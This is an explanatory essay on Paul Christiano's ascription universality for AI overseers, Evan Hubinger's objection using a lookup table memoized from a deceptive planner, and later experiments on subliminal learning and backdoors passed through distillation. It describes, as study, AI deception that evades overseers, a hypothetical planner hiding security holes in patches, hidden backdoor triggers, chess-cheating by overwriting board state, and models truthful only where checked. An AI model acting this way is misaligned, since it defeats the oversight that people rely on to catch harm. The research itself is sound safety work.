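# Evan Hubinger's "Nuances with ascription universality" and the limits of Paul Christiano's universality idea

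## What Christiano proposed in January 2019

In January 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined ascription universality, a property of question-answering AI systems. Roughly, a system with this property knows everything that another given system knows, including what the other system conceals or cannot express. Christiano, a founding member of OpenAI's safety team, wanted such a system to serve as overseer, the person or program that judges another AI's actions and so decides which actions training rewards. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, responded a month later with a short Alignment Forum post called "Nuances with ascription universality". He argued that an overseer could meet Christiano's condition and still approve a dangerous AI if the harmful reasoning had taken place during training and the finished model merely stored its results.

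Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines ascription universality. He chose the awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary and partly to save better names for the better definitions he expected to follow. Its background is two schemes for supervising AI systems whose work no single person could check.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Iterated amplification, Christiano's own scheme, starts with a weak AI assistant whose answers a person can still judge. In the amplification step, the person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to many copies of the assistant and combines their answers. The person and the copies together answer better than one copy would, but they are slow and use a lot of resources. In the distillation step, engineers train one faster model to reproduce the team's outputs. This model becomes the assistant for the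 next round, and the two steps alternate for as long as they keep producing better answers.

HCH, which stands for the deliberately self-referential "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised picture of where this leads. A person who must decide whether a new drug is safe might ask one copy of HCH about the liver and another about the statistics of the trial. Each copy is also a person who can consult further copies, forming a tree. The tree has no natural end, so any particular HCH has a budget that limits its computation or the number of human steps. In the other scheme, debate, two AIs argue before a human judge.

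Both schemes depend on the assumption that a large enough team of people can carry out any reasoning that works, however complicated. If some reasoning works but no such team can carry it out, an AI may come to use it without its overseer being able to follow.

Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything relevant that the overseen system knows. This matters because training strengthens whatever the overseer scores highly. For example, an AI asked to write an original novel might copy long stretches from one obscure book. Even if the overseer is smarter than the AI, it cannot search every book in print, so it mistakes the text for original work and gives it a high reward. The AI then learns to plagiarise.

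Another approach accepts that the overseer lacks some knowledge. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* starts from Christiano's earlier statement of the problem and proposes a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. An overseer who catches one plagiarist in a thousand could set the penalty at a thousand times the gain from copying, so that copying would lose on average. The scheme needs a method that has some chance of catching the forbidden act, and training has to run long enough for such a rare penalty to have an effect. Christiano's 2019 proposal instead tries to give the overseer the missing knowledge.

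### Ascribing beliefs

The definition compares A, the question-answering system that would serve as overseer, with C, which can be any computation, such as a neural network, the process that trained it, or a chess program.

Finding out what A believes is simple. We ask it. If A replies to a question about whether there are infinitely many twin primes with "probably", then we ascribe that belief to it. Christiano admitted that this would fail for a native Spanish speaker, or for anyone who was not answering honestly. He needed only a sufficient condition, and people who build A as part of a safety scheme will be relying on its answers anyway. (Getting honest answers from an AI is a problem in its own right, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study for facts hidden from the person asking.)

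With C, asking will not do, since C may have no language or may have something to hide. Christiano therefore allowed any reasonable ascription procedure, meaning any reasonable way of reading beliefs off a computation. *Towards formalizing universality* has these examples:

- Put questions to C in some encoding and take its answers at face value, or ask which beliefs about hidden facts would explain those answers.
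- Treat C as pursuing a goal and ask which beliefs would make sense of its behaviour. If a chess program makes a move and we assume that it is trying to win, we might infer that it expects Black to win a certain line of play, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one turn gained).
- Ask how C's behaviour depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then in some sense the program "knows" that 113327 is prime. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make this precise, because it means reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false.
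- Restrict attention to one condition, or to one part of C. A system that answers differently in Spanish and in English may receive two sets of beliefs. A component that arranges data in memory may receive beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

Most of these need nothing beyond C's behaviour. The one clear look inside is the last, where it picks out a component.

The procedures set the standard that A must meet, but nobody has to run them. Christiano deliberately made that standard high. He did not think there was a single answer even to what a human "really" believes, so he did not try to pick the correct procedure and instead required the overseer to compete with all the reasonable ones.

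Ascribing beliefs this generously adds less to the overseer's task than one might expect. In the comments, a reader asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that one can ascribe any fixed beliefs to it, even beliefs about which operations will please God. Such arbitrary beliefs don't make C harder for the overseer to match. Only work that C does and that causes its beliefs to be accurate makes it hard to match.

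### Dominance

The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. An obvious test would be greater accuracy about every quantity, but nothing could pass it. Someone who learns a true fact will still move a few estimates the wrong way: news of heavy rain in the hills raises our estimate of a flood downstream, and then the river stays low. Christiano instead compared beliefs from a standpoint. The overseer's beliefs, 𝔼¹, epistemically dominate the beliefs ascribed to C, 𝔼², if

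𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

Here X is any quantity with a bounded numerical value. For example, it may be 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not, in which case its expected value is the event's probability. 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are tables that give an expected value for every such quantity. 𝔼 without a superscript is our own expectation, where "we" are whoever has to decide whether to trust the overseer. Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is our best estimate of X once we have learned Φ. The right side is our best estimate, given the same information, of the overseer's estimate of X. If the two sides are always equal, nothing we could learn about either set of beliefs would make us depart from the overseer's.

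Suppose an AI proposes an action, and let X be 1 if the action leaks private data. The overseer puts the chance of a leak at 0.1, the beliefs ascribed to C put it at 0.7, and Φ is the report of both numbers. The right side of the equation is then 0.1, because Φ includes the overseer's figure. Dominance requires the left side to be 0.1 too, so our own estimate must still be 0.1 after we hear both numbers. If we would say 0.4, the equation fails, because we would think C knows something the overseer missed. If the 0.7 were a wild guess, we would stay at 0.1 and the equation would hold.

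Christiano used "nice" for properties that are simple to define and topologically open, meaning that when such a property holds, finitely many table entries, each known to finite precision, are enough to confirm it. He worried about quantities that refer to the overseer's own beliefs. For example, if X is defined as 1 when the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise, then no estimate is right. He thought continuity, which excludes such sudden jumps, was the minimum needed to prevent these paradoxes, but he was not certain that he had found exactly the right property.

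The equation also requires us to trust the overseer over ourselves, as well as over C. If Φ contains only the information that the overseer's estimate of X is about 0.1, our own estimate must also be about 0.1, whatever we thought before. The overseer must therefore know every particular fact that we know.

A commenter noticed this and asked what happens if X is a random number we have just thought of. The overseer cannot know it, so the equation fails for a reason that has nothing to do with C. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)], which requires only that further information not change our estimate once we have heard the overseer's. A reply showed that this condition can also fail when C knows nothing that the overseer does not. Suppose the overseer and C both know that one quantity is 2 and another is 8, and X is one of the two. We know that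 X is the second quantity, but we do not know its value. The overseer cannot tell which quantity X is, and so estimates it at 5. If we then hear that the overseer values the second quantity at 8, we change our estimate of X to 8, which violates the weaker condition.

### A family of overseers

Computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed A could dominate them all. Christiano therefore defined universality for a family of question-answerers A[C], each with resources suited to the computation C. The family is ascription universal, relative to our standpoint 𝔼 and a language for questions, if for every computation C the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

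In the idealised version, the overseer A[C] depends only on how complex C is. The candidates are a debate between debaters who never miss the best argument, and max-HCH, a variant of HCH with a perfect optimiser in place of a limited one. The practical version doesn't assume a perfect optimiser, and A[C] may use C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity throughout training. An HCH tree might use interpretability tools to find out what the network is computing and how this relates to its training data.

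The division raises two questions: whether the procedure would be universal if the optimisation were perfect, and whether weight sharing and interpretability are strong enough to substitute for perfect optimisation. Christiano expected no practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was. He also thought none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, and he preferred to work on the idealised case first.

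Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compared this to the universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. Asked for figures in the comments, he said he hoped to show, for example, that one max-HCH tree dominates another if its budget is k times as large, for some fixed k above 1. If k were 3, an overseer with three million steps would dominate a tree with one million.

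A cannot ignore C's methods just because we do not understand them, since we may still have reason to trust them. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a computation that searches through simple programs, keeps one that labels a set of training images well, and runs it on a new image. Much of modern machine learning has this form. We may have no idea how the program works, but its record gives us reason to expect good labels, so if we heard that it had detected a dog, we would revise our own estimate. An overseer that dismissed the program as unintelligible would therefore fail the equation. To satisfy it, the overseer has to work out what the program's methods imply about the image.

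### The argument for informed oversight

Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal. The most straightforward application of ascription universality is to informed oversight, and he gives a short argument for this in a companion post.

Let U(a) be how good an action a really is. The overseer cannot see U, so it rewards each action with its own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. Suppose the AI always takes whichever of two actions has the higher reward, and it takes a₁ over a₂. Then the overseer must have rated a₁ higher, so 𝔼¹[X] > 0, where X = U(a₁) − U(a₂). If we use that fact as Φ in the formula, the right side is positive. The left side must then be positive too, so we ourselves expect a₁ to be the better action. This conclusion holds however much we learn about what the AI believes, because the equation holds for every nice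 Φ.

In the example of the plagiarised novel, the AI copied from a book, and some reasonable procedure will ascribe to it the belief that the text came from that book. An overseer that dominates the AI's beliefs also has this information and can lower the AI's reward.

The assumption about the AI's choices excludes distribution shift, where an AI meets situations unlike those in its training, perhaps with no overseer left to reward it. For example, an AI that followed the rule "behave well until someone factors RSA-2048", a 617-digit product of two very large primes, would score perfectly throughout training. A universal overseer knows whatever the AI knows at the time, but the AI can hardly be said to "know" already that it will misbehave later. For such cases Christiano looked to additional methods, such as searching for imagined situations in which the AI would behave unacceptably.

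### Whose standpoint

Dominance is relative to 𝔼. Christiano would have liked A[C] to actually be better informed than C, but no overseer can achieve that, because C will sometimes get lucky with an assumption that A considers silly. He defends the weaker condition by arguing that people study AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for this expectation has dealt with the problem, though bad things may still happen. For example, if C designs a computer with a secret backdoor and we have reason to think the backdoor would work, then A[C] knows about it.

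An exception arises when someone searches through a large number of computations, because they may find one that fools A by luck. To address this, Christiano proposed applying universality to the whole process, including the search.

Universality also depends on whose standpoint one takes. A debate that Christiano judges may be universal from his standpoint, but a debate that Alice judges is not universal from his standpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano noted that Google's engineers could therefore conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs could disagree. This did not alarm him, because the same is true of any product.

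Security poses a harder problem. Christiano doubted that HCH or debate would be universal if the human accepted any input, because strange and complex inputs are likely to produce bad behaviour. He proposed restricting the human to a small, safe range of inputs. But the human then loses access to knowledge that only larger inputs can bring out, so the resulting system no longer knows everything we know and cannot be universal from our standpoint. We would have to judge it from the impoverished standpoint of someone who knows less than we do, and then ask whether that standpoint is good enough.

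A commenter saw no reason to accept such a verdict, arguing that people should by default distrust a standpoint less informed than their own and that the post gave no argument for doing otherwise. Christiano replied with the example of convincing someone that, if they knew little chemistry, they would expect an AI to yield good outcomes. He thought that person should be fairly happy with this. In his view, the AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but overall the person should not expect a safety problem.

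The reply works if the gap in knowledge has nothing to do with what the AI might do wrong. It is less reassuring if the AI knows chemistry and the impoverished judge does not, which is the situation informed oversight is meant to prevent. Christiano did not press the reply. He called the difficulty an artefact of a deficient definition, which he expected to change before anyone had to rely on an impoverished standpoint. He suggested that a better definition would probably deal directly with justified belief, which philosophers had studied at length without making the kind of progress he needed.

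### Which ascriptions are reasonable

Christiano named the word "reasonable" as the biggest source of informality in the definition. His guiding idea was that the ascription should not itself include the difficult reasoning. A program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem, because we would have done all the mathematics. Beyond this idea, he had examples but no rule. One hard case is whether a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside, has beliefs about them. Christiano assumed for the sake of discussion that some reasonable procedure would ascribe such beliefs to the program, and noted that the vagueness of "reasonable" was a problem here.

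Another commenter thought the problem went deeper. The commenter wrote that ascription amounts roughly to deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs, and that this has the same flaw as deducing its preferences from its outputs, which the commenter claimed to have shown was impossible in general, even with the help of simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this kind of result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. When we do not know how rational an agent is, its behaviour fits many combinations of goals and planning ability. A losing chess player may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. A preference for simple explanations does not single out the true combination, so we have to add assumptions about rationality that observation cannot supply. The commenter concluded that we would likewise be "prescribing"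 beliefs rather than ascribing them. Later work still relies on an assumption and examines how much follows from it. For example, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine what can be inferred about an agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

The objection is not decisive against Christiano's definition, as it would be if the definition required the one true set of beliefs. If the chess player's moves support two readings, the overseer must dominate the beliefs under both, so no one has to choose between them. But the objection does show that behaviour alone cannot determine the list of reasonable procedures. Somebody has to decide which assumptions about rationality to admit. If the list leaves out the reading under which an AI is plotting something, an overseer can pass the test without knowing about the plot.

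*Towards formalizing universality* also mentions briefly that dominance depends on how we describe the two computations, not only on their outputs. One program may use a lot of computation to estimate a quantity, while another has the same number written into it. We might trust the first and regard the second as a guess, even though their outputs are identical. Hubinger's objection concerns a program of the second kind, a lookup table that holds the results of reasoning done elsewhere.

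## Hubinger's objection, Christiano's reply and later evidence from distillation

Hubinger published *Nuances with ascription universality* on 12 February 2019. The post is only a few paragraphs long, and he credited part of it to points that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had made at a recent AI safety workshop.

Hubinger read universality as a formal version of honesty. On this reading, a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs tell us, given what we already know, as much as we could learn by ascribing beliefs to it in any other way. His post is about "any other way", the part of the definition that Christiano had left least precise.

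An AI that tries to deceive its programmers fails this test, as it should. It keeps its plan out of its stated beliefs, so someone who could ascribe beliefs to its hidden reasoning would learn things the programmers cannot get from its output. Hubinger then imagined "memoizing" the deceiver, or replacing it with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. He wanted the table to fail too, because it takes the same deceptive actions. But the table does no reasoning, so if we ascribe beliefs only by looking at a system's internal cognition, we will find nothing that conflicts with the table's stated beliefs and may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

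### A planner and its table

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 software patches for a company and labels each one "safe". It leaves a security hole in three of them, choosing patches whose usual reviewer is on holiday. An engineer then stores all 1,000 requests and answers in a table and switches the planner off. For each of those requests, the table returns the same patch and label that the planner gave.

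| How we ascribe beliefs | The planner | The table | The process that wrote the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the labels at face value | All 1,000 patches are safe | The same | The same |
| Assume the goal is to let an intruder in, and ask which beliefs explain the patches | Three patches have a hole that nobody will notice | The same, because the patches are the same | The same |
| Ask how the patches depend on the facts | With the reviewer at work, the patches would have been different, so the planner "knows" about the holiday | The entries are fixed, so the table "knows" nothing about the holiday | With the reviewer at work, the stored patches would have been different, so the process "knows" about the holiday |
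| Look at the internal reasoning | A search for holes that the reviewer will miss | A match between a request and a stored answer | The planner's search, which ran as part of the process |

Hubinger worries about someone who uses only the method in the bottom row and applies it only to the table. Reasoning from behaviour would still count against the table, but only after somebody finds a hole. An auditor who checks 50 of the patches at random will miss all three bad ones about 86% of the time. With the planner, good transparency tools would offer another route, since they could reveal its search for holes. With the table, even perfect transparency would only give the auditor a list of 1,000 patches to read one by one.

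Hubinger claimed that much of the optimisation behind a model's output happens during training, so anyone who looks only at the finished model will miss it. Training might produce an algorithm that does no optimisation of its own but is still unsafe because of what training put into it. He did not expect anyone to build an AI as a massive lookup table, but he thought a powerful amplified system might realistically produce something like the bad table when distilling another system.

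He thought the definition would be easy to repair. When we ascribe beliefs to a system, we can include those of any systems that helped create it, so the planner's beliefs would count as the table's. He thought a practical guarantee would be harder. He argued that even if researchers learned to make every part of a finished model transparent, that might not be enough unless they could do the same for the training process.

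### Christiano's comment

Christiano replied in a single comment. He said Hubinger's definition differed a little from his own, which requires the overseer to dominate every simple enough computation. He called Hubinger's version "probably a better approach in the long run" and found it slightly harder to argue with. He expected the "right" definition to work both for informed oversight and for securing HCH, which means keeping harmful reasoning from taking hold inside the tree. He added that Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure".

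Christiano said that the table is easy to dominate and that we can ignore any malicious thinking that went into its design. He thought we should worry instead about the training process that produced the table, which can be hard to dominate.

Dominance seems to ignore malicious thinking because it measures whether we would ever trust the beliefs ascribed to a computation over those of the overseer. Suppose the overseer rates patch 412 as safe, and someone ascribes to the table the belief that patch 412 lets intruders in. The table by itself is a list of stored text and has done no work that would make this belief accurate, so we still trust the overseer. The overseer therefore dominates the table, even though it approves a patch with a security hole.

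The process that wrote the table includes a planner that worked out where a hole could go and who would miss it. If we heard that this process "believed" patch 412 lets intruders in, we would change our minds. An overseer that dominates the process must therefore know about the hole already, and it will reject the patch whether the planner or the table supplies it. (Someone who knows that a capable planner filled the table might take the table's "beliefs" seriously too, but only because of what they know about the process.)

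### Whether the objection succeeds

Hubinger's objection works against a definition that ascribes beliefs only by looking inside the finished system, but Christiano's definition didn't do this. Most of the procedures in *Towards formalizing universality* rely on behaviour, and the computation that an overseer must dominate could already be a whole process, including any selection or training.

One of Christiano's January cases closely resembles Hubinger's. A process f designs a new reasoning process g, and we trust g only because we trust f and f trusts g. Christiano argued that an overseer able to dominate f would learn why f expected g to work, and could use that to dominate g. If f is the planner and g is the table, the overseer learns what the planner expected patch 412 to do.

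As a criticism of the definition, then, the post mostly warns against a reading that Christiano had not intended. Its stronger point is that an overseer may lack the resources and records it needs to oversee training. An overseer needs resources suited to the computation it oversees, and training is a far larger computation than one run of the finished model. If the planner spent an hour on each patch, the process that wrote the table took 1,000 hours, while a lookup takes a fraction of a second. An overseer with three times the resources of a lookup could not reconstruct the planner's work. The overseer also needs some record of the training. A company that downloads a model from another developer can examine every weight and still not know how training produced them.

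Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, called Hubinger's argument a good point in January 2020. He concluded that the overseer has to be universal with respect to all of training, as well as the agent it produces.

Hubinger's paraphrase caused some confusion. In October 2019 a reader quoted his definition next to Christiano's in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* and could not see how they were related. Hubinger's seems to measure how honest or transparent one system is, while Christiano's compares the knowledge of two systems. The reader gave the example of a streetlight with a light sensor. We can say that the streetlight believes it is dark outside when its lamp is on, and light outside when its lamp is off. No other way of ascribing beliefs to the streetlight tells us more, so it appears to pass Hubinger's test, although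 it would be useless as an overseer.

Hubinger in effect takes both the stated and the ascribed beliefs in Christiano's formula from the same system. His condition is also weaker than dominance, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the system over themselves. The streetlight has no beliefs about whether there are infinitely many twin primes, so it fails Christiano's condition.

The reader later guessed that Hubinger's definition was meant for the computation under oversight, and that an overseer able to understand such a computation's stated beliefs could dominate it. This fits how Hubinger used the definition, since he was asking whether the table was safe and never proposed it as an overseer. It also shows how easily a simple system can pass the test. If we look only at internal cognition, the table passes for the same reason as the streetlight, because it does no reasoning that its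 output could leave out.

### Traits that pass through distillation

Hubinger offered no evidence that distillation could pass on a harmful trait in a form that inspection would miss. Experiments since 2025 are relevant, but only by analogy, because they used neural networks that respond to new questions rather than lookup tables, and they tested how traits spread through training data, not universality.

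In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A "teacher" language model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers keep only the continuations that consist of numbers in the right format. They then train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on these continuations. The student is never trained on the instruction about owls, but when later asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

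The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all of their weights. This rose to 87% with the smallest possible version of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

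A few months earlier, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it was strongest for additions of medium size and vanished when all the weights were trainable. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the peak in the middle disappeared, and smaller additions gave stronger transfer. They also found that training all the weights can pass on the trait, but needs vastly more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer in a small model without LoRA. These results contradict the claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact.

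Their finding about context is more relevant to inspection. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, always with the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). With one size of addition, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was empty. An inspector who tested without the prompt could easily miss the trait. Direct questions can also fail to reveal it. Feng and colleagues report that many students, asked to name their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but brought up the teacher's animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story.

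A fondness for owls is harmless and simpler than a plan to sabotage three patches in 1,000. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to such a plan. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor. The students learned from number lists that contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names that the teachers had learned, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the prompts with male names or no name.

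In another of their experiments, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat against a chess engine, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. To check whether training on number lists causes cheating by itself, Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers without this tendency. Those students cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

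In both of these results, the students learned from more than the visible numbers. Training pushed them to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its most likely next symbols at each position in a list. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers, the backdoor still transferred, but it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

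Transfer also depends heavily on whether teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found none when the bases differed. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it toward the other, whatever the outputs are about. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a teacher to count letters. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on this task after learning from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

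Tang and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base, though this happens much less often. They compared small models that differed in known ways and counted how often a student showed more of the teacher's preference than every control student did. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students did so, and their preference for the teacher's animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. In iterated amplification, engineers might well build each new assistant from the same base as the last, which is the condition under which preferences transferred more often.

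The trait leaves traces in both the data and the student. Tang and colleagues took number lists from the original model, which had no preference to pass on, and replaced every number with a random draw. The draws matched the biased teacher only in how often each number came first in its continuations. These artificial lists reproduced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Someone who compared the lists with those of an ordinary model might notice the odd frequencies, but nothing about them would point to a preference for owls. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), with Hubinger as a co-author, found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model that learns from it.

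A student can carry a distinct internal trace of its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that push it towards some trait. They found that a student of a steered teacher always picks up the teacher's vector, even when the trait doesn't show in the student's answers. Hubinger's table held no such trace of the planner, so the analogy fails on this point. But Blank and colleagues knew the teacher's vector and could look for it in the student. An inspector who has only the student doesn't know which direction to check, and needs either information about the teacher, as Hubinger argued, or a method that works without it.

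*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method of the latter kind, which can identify and block hidden traits without harming the student's performance on its intended task. However, a search for a single vector may not find everything. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could fit to the letter-counting task raised the original model's score to 48.8%, short of the student's 59.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the original model with the vector got no answers right, while the student got 11.1% right.

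## Whether universality could be achieved: the discussion from 2019 to 2021

An overseer with complete records of an AI's training would still have to understand them. The people in an HCH tree reason by passing explicit questions and answers in words to one another, and some good reasoning may not divide into such exchanges. Alex Zhu raised this doubt in early 2019 in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Zhu asked whether HCH could dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his insights to his family goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

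### Checking an answer and finding one

Zhu quoted a story about Ramanujan and a puzzle. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, the numbers before house x add up to the same total as those after it. The task is to find n and x if the street has between 50 and 500 houses. The answer is n = 288 and x = 204, which anyone can check by adding up the numbers (each side comes to 20,706). Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, in which fractions are nested inside one another, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

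Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning can check such results, but he doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He understood universality to require reproducing them, though he allowed that he might be wrong. Dominance does require more than checking. Suppose the prover gives an unproved conjecture a 95% chance of being true. If its intuitions are usually right, we would take that estimate seriously, so the overseer needs an equally good one even without a proof to check.

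A later comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disputed the post's portrayal of Ramanujan. The puzzle reduces to a Pell equation, (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Every second approximation in the continued fraction for √2 gives a solution. For example, 17/12 gives n = 8 and x = 6, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the reduction within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

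The commenter concluded that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan. This makes Ramanujan less of a special case, but Zhu had also doubted that HCH could reproduce the intuitions of any mathematician since Ramanujan. Many people shared that doubt, according to Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020. They suspected that some thinking depends on sudden intuition, or on more context than a person can absorb in a short time, and that a tree of people with little time each could not provide the intuition or the context.

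### The cost of reverse-engineering

Wei Dai, who often discussed Christiano's proposals online, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. Christiano had assumed that an overseer needs only kN steps to dominate a computation of N steps, for some small fixed k.

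Dai thought the computation the overseer needed could easily grow faster than that. If it grew with the square of N, overseeing a computation of a million steps would take a trillion steps. He thought even super-polynomial growth, which eventually outpaces every fixed power of N, was possible. The overseer might have to untangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory to explain them. For a prover like Ramanujan, it might need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

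Dai also doubted that a scheme with this requirement could compete with ordinary machine learning. Training usually adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, in many small steps that are each chosen to improve the model's score. Dai reasoned that if the overseer understands everything the model does, the overseer is in effect programming it by hand through these small steps. He thought AIs that designed other AIs freely, as human programmers design software, would probably do better, and that machine learning without safety constraints would presumably do better still. If the comparison was fair, he saw little hope for iterated amplification.

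### Trusting a method because it works

Nobody confirmed or denied these guesses, so Dai put them in a separate question on 20 March 2019. The person who answered said that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply "because it works". If the prover's intuitions have always turned out right, people in the HCH tree can infer from that record that the prover outputs true statements, and trust its next intuition even where they cannot check it. They need to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts they cannot confirm from the record. The difficult case is a prover that outputs true statements in order to earn trust and exploit it later. An overseer that dominates the prover has to know about this plan, even though the prover's output gives no sign of it.

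Dai replied that a good record fits two hypotheses equally well. Either the prover always outputs true statements, or it does so only where the overseer can check. Because both hypotheses predict the same record, a longer one doesn't change the odds between them. Dai worried that the second hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%, which seemed unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgements. Even 1% could be too high, because if an overseer trusted 100 processes, each with an independent 1% chance of being reliable only where checked, the chance that all of them were reliable everywhere would be about 37%.

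The respondent asked where the 50% came from, and added that a process of this kind would probably not cause a catastrophe unless it was also working to make the system go wrong. The question is fair, because "true only where someone can check" is a more complicated rule than "true", and most processes have no reason to follow it. A deceptive planner does, so a good record is weakest as evidence against deceptive planning, which is where safety depends on it most.

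Dai then suggested that the overseer might need to understand a model only well enough to rule out malign behaviour. The respondent said that the overseer must know whatever facts the model "knows", harmful or not, but that this is less than understanding the model fully. In the example of linear regression, a program that fits a straight line to house prices and floor areas probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than working out the line by hand. This weakens the comparison with programming by nudges, since training can do work that the overseer never has to repeat. But the respondent didn't estimate how much work it would take to find out what a complicated model knows, so Dai's objection about the effort required remained.

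### Beliefs in an unfamiliar form

For the harder cases, the respondent pointed Dai to two examples in *Towards formalizing universality*, headed "Modeling" and "Alien reasoning". In both, a computation searches for a program f that gives the right answers to past questions, and then runs f on new ones. Christiano first gives an easier example, in which f makes deductions from axioms, such as that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions, see that the axioms explain the past answers, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. It can then deduce whatever f deduces.

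In the modelling example, f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. HCH can gain confidence in the simulated physics in the same way, but the simulation may give its results as positions of atoms. In the simulated room with Alice and Bob, HCH has to find out which atoms make up Alice before it can learn anything about her. Christiano called a proposed link between the atoms and Alice a bridging hypothesis, and HCH could test one by checking whether it explains things already known about her. He hoped that finding the link would not be much harder than finding the physics, because physics that explains facts about people must already encode part of it.

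The alien example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row stands for a statement, and row 0 stands for "the market will rise". The entry in row i and column j is supposed to be the probability that statements i and j are both true. The program considers only tables that obey certain rules of probability. For example, if statements i and j together imply statement k, the entry for i and j cannot be larger than the entry for i and k. The table must also be positive semidefinite, which ensures that no squared quantity has a negative expected value. The program chooses the qualifying table with the largest log determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and outputs its top left entry.

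Suppose this program has an excellent record, and row 7 stands for "the central bank will cut interest rates", although the program doesn't label it. The entry in row 7 and column 7 is 0.8. If the forecasts succeed because the whole table is accurate, the program has a well-founded "belief" about interest rates, and the overseer has to match it.

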